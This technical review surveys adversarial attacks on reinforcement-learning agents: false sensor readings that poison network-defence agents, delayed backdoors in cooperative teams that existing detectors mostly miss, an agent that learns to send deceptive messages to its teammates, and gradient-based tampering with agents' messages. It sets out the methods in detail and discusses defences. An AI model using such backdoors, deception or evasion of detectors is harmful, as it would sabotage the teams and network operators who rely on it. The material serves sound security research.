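*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) uses a network of 32 machines, or nodes, joined by 48 links. In software-defined networking, a central program controls the switches, so an agent can read the state of the whole network and reconfigure it from one place. An intruder starts on three nodes and tries to reach a critical server, taking over every node on the way.

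The experiments used two kinds of agent, a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). DDQN uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, which counteracts Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values. A3C learns action probabilities directly, and also learns to estimate how good each state is. Without tampering, the DDQN agent kept 21 nodes uncompromised and within reach of the server, and the A3C agent kept 20.

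Han and colleagues reason that a deployed defender would keep training on new data, giving an intruder a chance to tamper with its training. They first flipped the sign of 5% of the DDQN agent's rewards, choosing the flips that most increased its training error. This slowed the agent's learning, sometimes considerably, but it still learned the best actions.

False readings did far more damage, cutting the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. At each step the attacker made one healthy node look compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node look healthy (a false negative), picking the nodes that most reduced the appeal of the agent's preferred action.

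This attacker could inspect the agent and falsify any reading on the network. Han and colleagues also tested an attacker that could create false positives on only two nodes and false negatives on only two. This weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved less than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. Having the attacker use a surrogate model instead of inspecting the agent made only a slight further difference. Attacks also remained effective when they were limited to the first three steps of each training episode.

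### A larger network and a less informed attacker

The attacker in the 2018 study knew the whole network. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), Han, Hubczenko and colleagues built a different network of 100 nodes and 172 links in an emulator and let the attacker see only part of it. The attacker sees 34 nodes and 46 links in one setup, and 51 nodes and 80 links in the other. The defender sees every node and link, so the partial observability in the title applies only to the attacker.

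The defender's input is 272 bits, one for each node showing whether it is compromised and one for each link showing whether it is up. A detection system supplies the node readings and catches 90% of compromises. Han and colleagues found no obvious change in the results as long as the system caught at least 75%. At each step the defender can isolate and patch one node, reconnect one node and its links, migrate the critical server to one of a few prepared locations, or do nothing.

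The reward is −1 if the intruder holds a critical server or the defender attempts an invalid action, such as isolating a node that is already isolated. Otherwise it is

r_t = 1 − α (U_t / |N|) βᵗ − C_t r_c βᵗ − r_m,

where U_t is the number of nodes the server can't reach, |N| is the total number of nodes, C_t is the number of nodes the intruder took in this step, and r_c is the penalty for each of them. The migration cost r_m applies only when the server moves. The constants α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 makes the penalties grow with time, which favours quick containment.

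In the first setup, the best policy isolates four nodes in a particular order and preserves 92 of the 100. In the second, it isolates five and preserves 82. Even a defender that nobody has tampered with does worse in the second setup, because the intruder can spread only along links it knows about and it knows more links in that setup.

### How the attacker chooses its false readings

The readings are zeros and ones, so the attacker can't nudge them along a gradient as it could with an image. It tries out individual changes instead:

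1. The attacker trains its own DDQN agent, the surrogate, on the part of the network it can see.
2. While the real defender is training, each step produces a record (s, a, s′, r): the old state, the action, the new state and the reward. The attacker intercepts it.
3. The surrogate picks the best action a′ for the new state s′.
4. The attacker flips each reading it is able to falsify, one at a time, and notes how far the surrogate's value for a′ falls.
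5. It keeps the one or two false positives and the one or two false negatives that lower the value most, and the defender receives the altered state s′ + δ.

Han and colleagues chose this method after it beat three alternatives in preliminary trials: altering rewards, flipping readings at random, and choosing false states that minimise the defender's reward. A defender can evidently still learn when its detector misses one compromise in ten, but a few deliberately chosen errors at each step can ruin its training.

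A five-node network illustrates the effect of a single step. Nodes A, B and C lead in a chain to the server S, and a fifth node, D, connects only to S. The intruder holds A and B. In each of the two remaining steps, the defender either waits or isolates A, B or C, and the intruder then takes the next node towards S if it can. With α = β = 1, r_c = 0.3 and no discounting, isolating B cuts the server off from A and B, so each step earns 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and the total is 1.2. If the defender waits, the intruder takes C and the step earns 0.7. The defender then has to isolate C, which cuts off three nodes and earns 0.4, for a total of 1.1.

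The table gives the value of each action if the readings were true.

| Readings | Isolate A | Isolate B | Isolate C | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (A and B compromised) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A falsely healthy | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| B falsely healthy | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C falsely compromised | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| B falsely healthy, C falsely compromised | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

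Suppose the attacker can't see D, but its surrogate has learned these values exactly. The best action is to isolate B. A false positive on C cuts the value of isolating B from 1.2 to −1, because an intruder on C would take the server next. The defender isolates C instead and loses a healthy node without any benefit.

The false readings damage learning at the next update, when a DDQN agent moves its value for the previous action towards the reward it received plus the value of the best action in the new state. The best action is worth 1.2 with the correct readings but 0.5 with both false ones, so the agent lowers its value for the previous action. It also gets less practice at isolating B when it should.

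The example also shows a weakness in the attack. Isolating B is worth 1.2 whether the attacker hides A or B, so the two choices score the same on the attacker's measure. But only hiding B changes the outcome, because the defender then isolates A and the intruder advances to C. The measure is based only on the value of one action. Han and colleagues also describe a version for A3C agents that lowers the action's probability, which does compare the action with the alternatives. The measured damage may therefore understate what a better-designed attack could do.

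### What the false readings did

The attacks worked against both kinds of agent in both setups. In a significant percentage of runs, the intruder took the critical server or the defender preserved fewer nodes than it should have. The strongest attack used the 51-node view, with eight candidate nodes for false positives and two for false negatives, and introduced two false positives and two false negatives per step. The defenders lost the server in almost every run against this attack.

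Attackers that saw more nodes generally did more harm. Han and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate, which resembles the defender more closely when it trains on a larger part of the network. The five-node example suggests another benefit of a wider view. An attacker that knew about D could report it as compromised, and the defender would isolate D while the intruder took C. But the two setups also differ in how far the intruder can spread, and that difference alone had cut the best result from 92 nodes to 82. Varying what the surrogate sees while keeping the intruder's reach fixed would separate these effects.

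Counterintuitively, with six candidates for false positives, adding one false positive and one false negative per step did more harm than adding two of each, in both setups and against both agents. Han and colleagues explain that adding fewer per step probably poisons more steps of each episode. That would follow if each candidate is useful only about once, since six candidates would then last six steps at one per step but only three steps at two per step.

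False readings can also work against each other. In the five-node example, hiding B alone lets the intruder advance, but adding a false positive on C makes the defender isolate C, which happens to block the intruder's path. Because the attacker scores each reading separately, it can't detect such interactions.

Han and colleagues don't report how the poisoned agents behaved after the false readings stopped. The attack would be much more serious if the agents had permanently learned the wrong policy than if they recovered once their sensors were clean.

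### Transfer from the surrogate to the victim

The surrogate was always a DDQN agent, yet its false readings also harmed A3C agents, which learn differently. In the 2018 study, attacks using surrogates also did nearly as well as those with direct access to the target, even when the surrogate and target used different algorithms. Researchers already knew that attacks could transfer between classifiers, as Behzadan and Munir recount in *The Faults in Our π*s* (2018). Han and colleagues conclude that keeping a defender's model secret is not an effective countermeasure.

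That conclusion holds for the model's parameters, but their attacker knew more than the term black-box suggests. To keep the attack practical, they let the attacker falsify only a short list of nodes, which they chose by running the attack without that limit and counting which nodes it selected most often. The lists differ between the DDQN and A3C agents, so the attacker must either try the attack on each target beforehand or know in some other way how the target behaves. In the 2018 study, the lists came from white-box runs and were reused in the black-box attacks. A stricter test would build the list from the surrogate alone and use it against every victim.

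Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) point out in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker needs access to the training environment to train a surrogate from scratch, or records of the victim's observations and actions to train one by imitation. An intruder with a partial map of the network could simulate the visible part, but would also have to guess the defender's reward formula and available actions.

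Attackers may not always need a surrogate, however. Andam and colleagues attacked trained cooperative teams by learning to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations. They then searched for small changes that made the predictions fail, so that the agents' views of the situation no longer matched. Across 22 tasks, including warehouse robots and StarCraft battles, this attack matched or beat attacks that used imitation-based surrogates in several cases. Observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough. The observations in these tasks are numbers that can be shifted slightly, unlike the bits in Han and colleagues' network.

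### Reversing the false readings

The 2018 study tested a simple defence against poisoning. Whenever the agent chose an action deliberately and received a positive reward, the defence raised the reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, to encourage actions that the attacker was trying to suppress. Early results were good, but the method didn't work well on the 100-node network.

Its replacement, the inversion defence, runs the attack backwards. For each record, the defender finds the action a′ with the highest value under its network in the state it received. It flips each node's reading in turn and measures how much the value of a′ rises. It then keeps the flips that raise the value most, up to the number of readings it assumes the attacker has falsified, and trains on the corrected record, either alone or alongside the original. The defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker sees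 or controls.

Han and colleagues tested the defence against the strongest attack, with two false positives and two false negatives per step. The defender assumed one, two or three of each, so its assumption was wrong in two of the three tests. The proportion of runs in which the intruder took the server fell from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. This is a large improvement, but a critical server needs a far lower rate.

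They also ran the defence without an attack, while the defender still assumed two false readings of each kind. In most cases the agent still learned the best actions, and where a DDQN agent fell short, it preserved only one node fewer. This matters because the defence does not require a correction to achieve a minimum gain, so it may alter several correct readings at every step.

The attacker in the strongest version tries at most ten nodes per step, but the defender has to try all 100. Han and colleagues say this slows training significantly, and suggest checking only the nodes whose readings matter most.

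A more basic problem is that the attacker lowers the value of the best action in the true state, but the defender picks its reference action from the state it receives, which may already be false. In the five-node example, a false positive on C makes isolating C look best, so the defence searches for changes that raise the value of isolating C. Clearing the false reading leaves that value at 0.8, so the search does not favour that correction. If the reference were isolating B, the same correction would raise the value from −1 to 1.2, making it easy to identify.

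The defence can therefore undo tampering reliably only if the best action still ranks first under the false readings. The improvement in the experiments suggests that this happened often, or that imperfect corrections were enough to disrupt the attack. Han and colleagues don't report how often the defence restored the true state, a figure that would help decide between these explanations.

The attacker also never adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker could, for example, favour false readings that change which action looks best, since those also mislead the defender's search. In 2018 the group listed attackers who know the defence as future work, but the 2019 study didn't include one. Behzadan and Munir had already warned, in a review of machine-learning defences, that such defences tend to be weak against adaptive attackers. The 30% figure therefore measures protection against one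 known method of attack.

### Backdoors in cooperative teams

The attack by Han and colleagues degrades a defender's performance throughout, so the owner would probably notice before relying on it. A backdoored agent is harder to detect because it performs normally in tests and fails only when the trigger appears. But backdoor attacks usually assume an attacker with more access, who either trains the agent, for example as a contractor, or retrains it before it joins the team.

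*BACKDOORL* (Wang et al., 2021) presented an early backdoor attack for games between two opponents, using the opponent's moves as the trigger. In four such games, the victim's win rate was 17% to 37% lower when the backdoor was active. A cooperative team is harder to attack because teammates may compensate for one failing member and the agents may not see the trigger.

MARNet, by Chen, Zheng and Gong (2023), puts a backdoor in every agent. A previously trained expert model identifies the worst actions, and altered team rewards train the agents to take those actions when the trigger appears. One4All, by Zheng and colleagues (2023), needs only one backdoored agent, which takes a harmful action when a distance condition is met.

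Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, use one hostile agent to set off backdoors in its teammates. Because of partial observability, the teammates may miss its signal, and repeating the signal increases the risk of detection. The attacker therefore trains the hostile agent to judge when a signal will register:

- Two neural networks encode the teammates' observations. One is random and fixed, and the other learns to match it on ordinary episodes. A large mismatch then marks an observation unlike those in normal play.
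- The hostile agent earns the average mismatch it causes in its teammates' next observations, minus a fixed cost for every signal.
- The teammates learn to fail after the unusual observations and to behave normally otherwise.

Chen and colleagues report that a few signals were enough to cause the failure. A journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), adds a study of defences.

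### One backdoored agent against its own team

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent measurements. The attacker retrains one member of a fully trained team and leaves the others unchanged. The trigger is a sequence of movements by an enemy unit near that agent over four or five steps. The agent recognises the sequence using the memory that normally helps it cope with partial observability, then misbehaves for 20 or 40 steps.

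During those steps in training, the agent's normal reward gives way to

r = (1 − λ) r_FS + λ r_AD.

The first term, r_FS, grows as the teammates' next observations come closer to those recorded at the team's worst moment in earlier play. The second, r_AD, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of the backdoored agent's action. To calculate it, the attacker runs each step twice in the simulator, once with the agent's normal action and once with the harmful one. Only 2% to 5% of training episodes contained the trigger.

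Fang and colleagues tested three training algorithms in StarCraft battles. VDN and QMIX combine individual Q-values into a team value, while MAPPO uses a central critic. The table shows how often the teams won.

| Team size | Algorithm | Original team | With backdoor, no trigger | With backdoor, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
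| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 5 | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3 | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |

After the trigger, the backdoored agent left the main battle but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some of them followed it into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. In a pursuit game with eight agents, the team took longer to catch its targets.

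The results for eight agents are the most informative. A team of three might lose simply because one member stops fighting, and Fang and colleagues don't report a comparison with an agent that merely goes idle. When they varied the reward in the attack on VDN, the win rate fell by 96.7% relative to the original team with both terms weighted equally, by 84.4% with the first term alone and by only 16.4% with the second alone, so briefly distracting teammates achieves little on its own. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version of the attack, trained partly by reversing the agent's normal reward, which reached a success rate of 91.6%.

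The backdoor lowered MAPPO teams' win rates by three to seven percentage points even without the trigger. An owner with a clean team for comparison might notice the drop, but an owner who outsourced the training wouldn't have a clean team.

Existing detectors mostly failed. Two methods designed for image classifiers look for unusual patterns inside the neural network, and neither could separate 950 triggered samples from 28,000 normal ones. A third, BIRD, was built for reinforcement learning and searches for an input that causes a sudden drop in reward. It detected two of the nine backdoored StarCraft models. Fang and colleagues explain that existing detectors are designed for harmful actions that coincide with the trigger, whereas their agent acts harmfully only after the trigger ends. They consider detecting such delayed backdoors an open problem.

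### Poisoning with less access

The attacker in *BLAST* controls one agent's training completely, but attackers with less control can also do damage. Wu et al. (2022), in *Model and Method*, tampered only with the choice of actions during a team's training. Learning agents regularly try random actions to explore, so the attacker kept its changes small enough to pass for exploration. The team's performance still suffered significantly. *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* shows theoretically that corrupting one agent's feedback can mislead a whole group, and that algorithms that converge faster are more vulnerable.

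Attackers can also corrupt training through the policies that agents share with one another. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) splits a backdoor among the policies shared by several malicious agents. Each policy contains only part of the backdoor, which makes it harder to detect, but a benign agent that learns from all of them ends up with the complete backdoor in its own policy.

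*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies a trained agent for the victim to practise with or against, and does not need to tamper with the victim's observations or rewards. The agent makes only legitimate moves, but after certain trigger actions it behaves so that a poor response by the victim is rewarded during training, and the victim learns that response. The attack works in both cooperative and competitive settings and performs as well as earlier ones that required much more access. Network defenders usually train against a ready-made red agent, so downloading one from an untrusted source could expose them to the same kind of attack.

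## Experiments that alter messages between cooperating agents

An attacker who had no access to a team of agents during training may still be able to access the messages they exchange afterwards. Researchers have tested attacks on these messages mostly in small games and simulated traffic, and none of the experiments below involves network defence.

### A teammate that learns to mislead

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn to deceive its teammates without being rewarded for deception. In their grid worlds, each agent turns what it observes into a vector and sends it to agents within a set distance, which combine it with their own information and pass the result on. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with a new agent trained to maximise only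 its own reward while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

In the two coverage tasks, six agents explore a grid and earn a reward for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In the split version, only cells on the right side count. In path planning, 16 agents travel to separate goals, and no two can occupy the same cell. The table gives the average return per agent with and without communication from the newcomer.

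| Task | Original team | Team with silent newcomer | Team with communicating newcomer | Silent newcomer | Communicating newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Communication raised the newcomer's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. The comparison with a silent newcomer separates the effect of its messages from that of its selfish moves. In path planning, each teammate lost about 1 point because of the moves alone and another 19 because of the messages. In all three tasks, the misled agents also did worse on average than a cooperative team that didn't communicate.

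To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The cooperative agents' messages decoded to accurate maps of where they had been, but the newcomer's decoded to false maps.

The newcomer's deceptive messages made no difference when the agents worked in separate areas and had nothing to compete for. When the team resumed training alongside the newcomer, the team recovered most of its loss, and the newcomer ended up with less reward than it had earned without sending messages. The attack therefore depended on the teammates' policies staying fixed, as they often do after deployment.

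### Small changes to shared sensor data

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that perform a perception task without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, vehicles detect other vehicles by sharing and combining feature maps, which are intermediate results that a neural network computes from sensor data. The attacker makes small changes to one shared map.

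One altered map could severely reduce the system's performance, but the attack grew weaker as more honest vehicles contributed maps. Tu and colleagues also found that attacks prepared on a surrogate model were weaker than white-box attacks. The attack therefore seems to do the most damage when the team is small and the attacker knows the victim in detail.

### A learned attacker inside one agent

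Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, returned to agents that choose actions. Their attacker takes over one team member and adds a learned vector δ to each message m it would have sent, so teammates receive m + δ. In another version, they receive a blend of m and δ. The compromised agent otherwise behaves normally. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a small penalty for moving the message far from the original. It doesn't need the victims' parameters, but it needs practice with the team and a record of the team's rewards.

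Xue and colleagues attacked three communication methods:

- CommNet, which averages incoming messages, controlled three predators hunting six prey. The team's return fell by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalises failed catches.
- TarMAC, in which each receiver gives more weight to the messages it finds relevant, controlled cars at road junctions. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% with up to five cars, and from 94.9% to 88.75% with up to 20.
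- NDQ, which trains agents to communicate as little as possible, controlled small StarCraft teams. Their win rate fell sharply. In one of the battles only a single unit can locate the enemy, so its teammates depend on what it tells them.

The CommNet figures may understate the danger, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker once the team's return reached a preset level. Early in that training, when the added vectors were little more than random noise, the return hardly changed.

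In Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, random messages did about as much damage as a learned attack. In a StarCraft battle with nine agents, the learned attack cut the win rate of T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to contact, from 81.2% to 27.8%, and random messages cut it to 32.1%. In a traffic task, the success rate was 45.8% under the learned attack and 43.6% under random messages.

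The difference may arise because these random messages could take any valid value, whereas Xue and colleagues began with noise added to a genuine message. The traffic result also suggests that the learned attacker was some way from the best attack. Ma and colleagues found that about 30% of T2MAC's channels carried nearly 70% of its communication, which makes the agents vulnerable to the loss of a few links.

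### Altering a message and sending a false one

The newcomer studied by Blumenkamp and Prorok and the attacker studied by Xue and colleagues both send false messages as team members. An attacker can also alter genuine messages in transit without compromising any agent. A harmful message does the same damage either way, because the receiving network gets the same numbers.

The attacker's position also affects how easily the attack can be detected. A compromised agent may be identified by its behaviour, so Xue and colleagues changed only its messages. An attacker who intercepts messages between agents can send different versions to different receivers. Sun and colleagues point out that the senders still behave normally, which makes it hard to work out whose messages are false. Cryptographic signatures would expose changes made in transit, but a compromised agent can sign its own false messages.

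Studies also limit the attacker in different ways. The certificate by Sun and colleagues covers arbitrary changes to a minority of messages. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) gives the attacker a fixed probability of altering each message and no limit on the size of the change. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen and colleagues, limits the size of the change and concentrates on where and when an alteration does the most harm, a question earlier studies had left aside.

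### One victim and a limited change

Standen and colleagues note that earlier attackers picked messages without regard to their effect, or faced teams so small that there was only one message to alter. Their attacker has full knowledge of the trained agents and can read and change the messages between them. At each step it decides whether to attack, which agent to target, which of that agent's incoming messages to alter and how. The altered message may differ from the original by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.

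The study distinguishes attack success from attack impact. Attack success is the share of attacked steps on which the victim's action changes, and attack impact is the effect on the team's performance. An attack can change the victim's action on a large share of attacked steps without affecting the team's performance.

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, with Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and −3. It normally takes A. If an attacker makes it take B, the attack has succeeded, but the expected return falls by only 0.1. Making it take C lowers the expected return by 8.0, as much as 80 switches to B.

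The usual attack doesn't distinguish between B and C. To calculate which change to a message will help, it first converts the Q-values into probabilities,

p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ_b e^Q(b),

which gives A 52.5%, B 47.5% and C 0.02%. The attacker then changes the message to increase a quantity called the loss. Standen and colleagues compare three. In the formulas, D(a) is the gap between the highest Q-value and the Q-value of action a.

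- The untargeted loss is −log p(best action). Increasing it makes the original choice less likely and treats all alternatives as equally good.
- The maximum loss is log p(worst action). Increasing it pushes the agent towards the action it originally valued least.
- The weighted loss is Σ D(a) log p(a) / Σ D(a). Increasing it makes every inferior action more likely, with most weight on the worst ones.

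The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three Q-values up or down at the start of the attack.

| Action | Q-value | Cost of switching to it | Untargeted | Maximum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.1 | +0.47 | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| C | −3.0 | 8.0 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.99 |

The untargeted attack makes the agent choose B instead of A and has almost no effect on C. The other two attacks make both good actions less likely and C more likely. They hardly differ here because C is the only bad action. If B had a Q-value of −2.5 instead, the weighted loss would give B 48% of the weight and C 52%, so the attack could push the agent towards whichever was easier to induce.

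It is harder to make an agent switch to a more harmful action. If the permitted change can narrow the gap between two Q-values by at most 1, the untargeted attack always succeeds and the team loses 0.1, while the maximum-loss attack always fails and the team loses nothing. If the attacker can narrow the gap by more than 8, the team loses 8.0 under the maximum-loss attack. Standen and colleagues designed the weighted loss as a compromise between the risk of failing and the risk of doing little harm.

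### Choosing the message, the agent and the moment

The attacker makes its other choices using gradients, which show how much the loss would change if each number in a message changed slightly. It uses the sum of the absolute values of a message's gradients as a measure of how vulnerable that message is.

Suppose a defender receives two messages of two numbers each. The gradients are 0.3 and −0.5 for the first message and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second, so their absolute values add up to 0.8 and 0.3. An attacker that can alter one message picks the first because its total is higher. The attacker does the same calculation for every agent and targets the one with the highest total, but only if that total exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes attacks more frequent.

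After choosing its target, the attacker alters the message in 20 steps of size 0.1. Each step moves the message in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and the attacker scales the change back whenever it exceeds the limit.

The choice of loss also affects the timing of the attack. The untargeted loss has a steep gradient when the agent is almost indifferent between its best options, as it is between A and B, and a nearly flat one when the agent strongly prefers one option. Attacks timed by this loss therefore tend to come when a different choice is likely to be harmless. The maximum loss keeps a steep gradient when the agent strongly prefers one option, which is often when a mistake would be harmful.

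For comparison, Standen and colleagues took six timing rules from earlier work on single agents, used them to choose the victim as well, and combined them with randomly selected messages and the untargeted loss. One rule triggers an attack when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is large. In the example that gap is 8.0, so the rule would trigger an attack, but the attacker would gain little from the good timing because the untargeted loss would only change the victim's action from A to B.

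### Results by environment

The experiments used five tasks. In the navigation task, three agents with a limited view look for a particular location. Two predator-prey tasks have three predators and six prey. The first allows moves in four directions, and the second also allows diagonal moves. In two traffic tasks, cars choose between stopping and going. The small one has one intersection and up to five cars, and the large one has four intersections and up to 20 cars. The penalty is 10 points for each collision, plus a small amount for time on the road.

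The first set of teams shared their raw observations. The table gives the average reward per episode when the attacker intervened on about half of the steps. The last column shows the most damaging of the six older rules for each task.

| Task | No attack | Maximum loss | Weighted loss | Most damaging older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Predator-prey, four directions | 42.4 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
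| Predator-prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| Small traffic | −1.33 | −9.82 | −8.77 | −8.03 |
| Large traffic | −28.2 | −218.4 | −210.6 | −188.7 |

Damage was by far the greatest in the large traffic task. Without an attack, the cars had 0.14 collisions per episode, and nearly all of the −28.2 score came from time on the road. Under the maximum-loss attack, they had 18 collisions per episode.

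In the predator-prey tasks, the new attacks were about as damaging as the best older rule at this attack rate. They did more damage with diagonal moves when the attacker intervened on three-quarters of steps, where the weighted loss cut the reward to 17.1, compared with 19.8 for the best older rule. In navigation, an older rule was clearly more damaging at the middle rate, although the maximum loss gave the lowest average reward at the highest rate. More frequent attacks didn't always do more harm. In large traffic, the maximum-loss attack became less damaging at the highest rate (−177.6), while the rule based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values became more damaging (−261.1).

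The experiments covered 30 scenarios, counting both communication methods and three attack rates. The new attacks did the most damage in half of them, and in those scenarios Standen and colleagues report a mean improvement of 42% over the older methods. Choosing messages by gradient was at least as effective as choosing them at random in 29 scenarios.

That last figure includes many near-ties. The choice of message should matter most in large traffic, which has up to 20 cars. Yet at the middle rate the maximum-loss attack scored −227.7 with random messages and −218.4 with ranked ones, which if anything favours random selection. In the three-agent tasks, an agent receives only two messages from teammates, so there are few to choose from. The clearest gains from ranking came in predator-prey with diagonal moves.

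### Success without damage

Another older rule, the max-min ratio, changed the victim's action on every attacked step in large traffic, but the team's reward was −29.4, barely below its normal level, with 0.16 collisions per episode. The rule based on the gap between Q-values changed the action on 96% of attacked steps and lowered the reward to −188.7. Both methods use the same loss and choose messages at random in the same way, so the difference must come from which agent is attacked and when.

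The formula for the max-min ratio suggests an explanation. It divides the highest Q-value by one plus the lowest, and the attacker acts when the result is large. In traffic every reward is a penalty, so the Q-values should be negative. Values of −2 and −2.1 then give a ratio of 1.8, while −2 and −10 give only 0.2. The rule therefore tends to trigger attacks when stopping and going are about equally good, and forcing a change then does no harm.

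Timing also seems to explain why the new losses worked so well in traffic. With only two actions, any change of action is a change to the worst one, so all three losses push in the same direction and can differ only in how they rank victims and moments. Yet with ranked messages at the middle rate, the reward was −31.7 under the untargeted loss and −218.4 under the maximum loss. The maximum and weighted losses are identical here, so the gap between their rewards (−218.4 and −210.6) probably reflects chance or the threshold setting.

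A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of a team's vulnerability, and an attack may be harmless only because the attacker timed it badly. If Standen and colleagues had tried only the max-min ratio, the large traffic team would have looked robust.

### Much smaller effects on RIAL

The second set of teams used RIAL, in which agents learn to send symbols from a small vocabulary. The vocabulary had four possible messages, each a pair of numbers that were either 1 or −1. The table shows the maximum-loss attack at two attack rates.

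| Task | No attack | Half of steps attacked | Three-quarters attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Predator-prey, four directions | 38.8 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Predator-prey, diagonal moves | 35.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Small traffic | −1.85 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Large traffic | −25.8 | −24.9 | −26.1 |

The damage was small outside navigation. In predator-prey with diagonal moves, the team still caught as many prey as before, though the reward formula implies that failed attempts at a catch rose from about 10 per episode to 22. In the large traffic task, the maximum-loss attack almost never changed a car's action.

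The most damaging attack on RIAL in large traffic was the max-min ratio rule, which had been harmless against shared observations. At the highest rate, it lowered the reward to −32.8 and raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67 per episode, although the share of changed actions rounded to zero. A RIAL agent chooses a message as well as an action, so the attack may have changed the messages the victim sent to its teammates. The success rate would not reflect those changes if it counts only movements.

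### Attacks that helped the team

Some attacks improved the team's performance. In navigation with shared observations, when attacks affected a quarter of the steps, seven of the eight raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. In navigation with RIAL, one attack doubled the team's reward from 0.68 to 1.38, but the same method at the highest rate reduced it to 0.03.

Standen and colleagues attribute this to training having settled on a local optimum, a policy that small adjustments couldn't improve even though better ones existed. A forced mistake can then move an agent out of an unproductive routine. Andam and colleagues found a similar effect when they altered observations instead of messages. In one food-gathering task, the two weakest settings of their attack shortened episodes by 6% and 10%, while the strongest lengthened them by 23%.

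These results contradict an assumption behind the new losses, that the agents' Q-values are accurate. The attacker uses the victim's Q-values to decide which action is worst, so if they are wrong, it may push the victim towards a useful action. An attacker that learned from the actual reward, as Xue and colleagues' did, would not have this weakness, though it would need much more training.

### Are discrete messages safer?

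The RIAL results could mean that discrete messages are hard to corrupt, or that the agents had learned to mostly ignore them. In the second case, false messages would do little harm, but the agents would also gain little from communicating.

Without an attack, the RIAL team did much worse than the observation-sharing team in navigation (0.68 against 1.56) and somewhat worse in small traffic and the first predator-prey task. It did equally well in predator-prey with diagonal moves and slightly better in large traffic. There, sharing full observations brought no visible benefit over messages with four possible values, yet it exposed the team to a loss of 190 points under attack, so a policy can evidently come to depend on a channel without gaining much from it.

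Researchers could help separate the explanations by replacing all messages with a constant and measuring how much performance each team loses. If the RIAL team lost almost nothing, its robustness would be of little value. Standen and colleagues don't report such a test.

The limit on how far an attacker can change a message also favours RIAL. Neighbouring symbols, such as (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are a distance of 2 apart, so an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can't turn one into the other and can only send values outside the vocabulary. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could replace any such value with the nearest valid message. With these four symbols, that correction would undo every change shorter than 1.

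An attacker would then have to replace whole symbols, which the experiments didn't test. Replacement could be more harmful than a small shift, because the receiver has learned to act on every valid symbol. The results for RIAL are therefore weak evidence about how a team would respond to a well-chosen false symbol.

The same limit would have a different effect in CAGE 4, the challenge with five network defenders, where messages consist of eight bits. If the bits enter the neural network as zeros and ones, a distance of 1 is enough to flip one of them. In the message scheme by Castro and colleagues, one flipped bit can change a report of no malicious activity into a report of a compromise. The altered message would also be valid, so correcting it to the nearest valid message would not undo the change.

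The results for NDQ are further evidence that sparse communication does not guarantee safety. NDQ keeps messages to a minimum, but the attack by Xue and colleagues still did great damage in battles where the agents needed those messages.

### White-box access and small games

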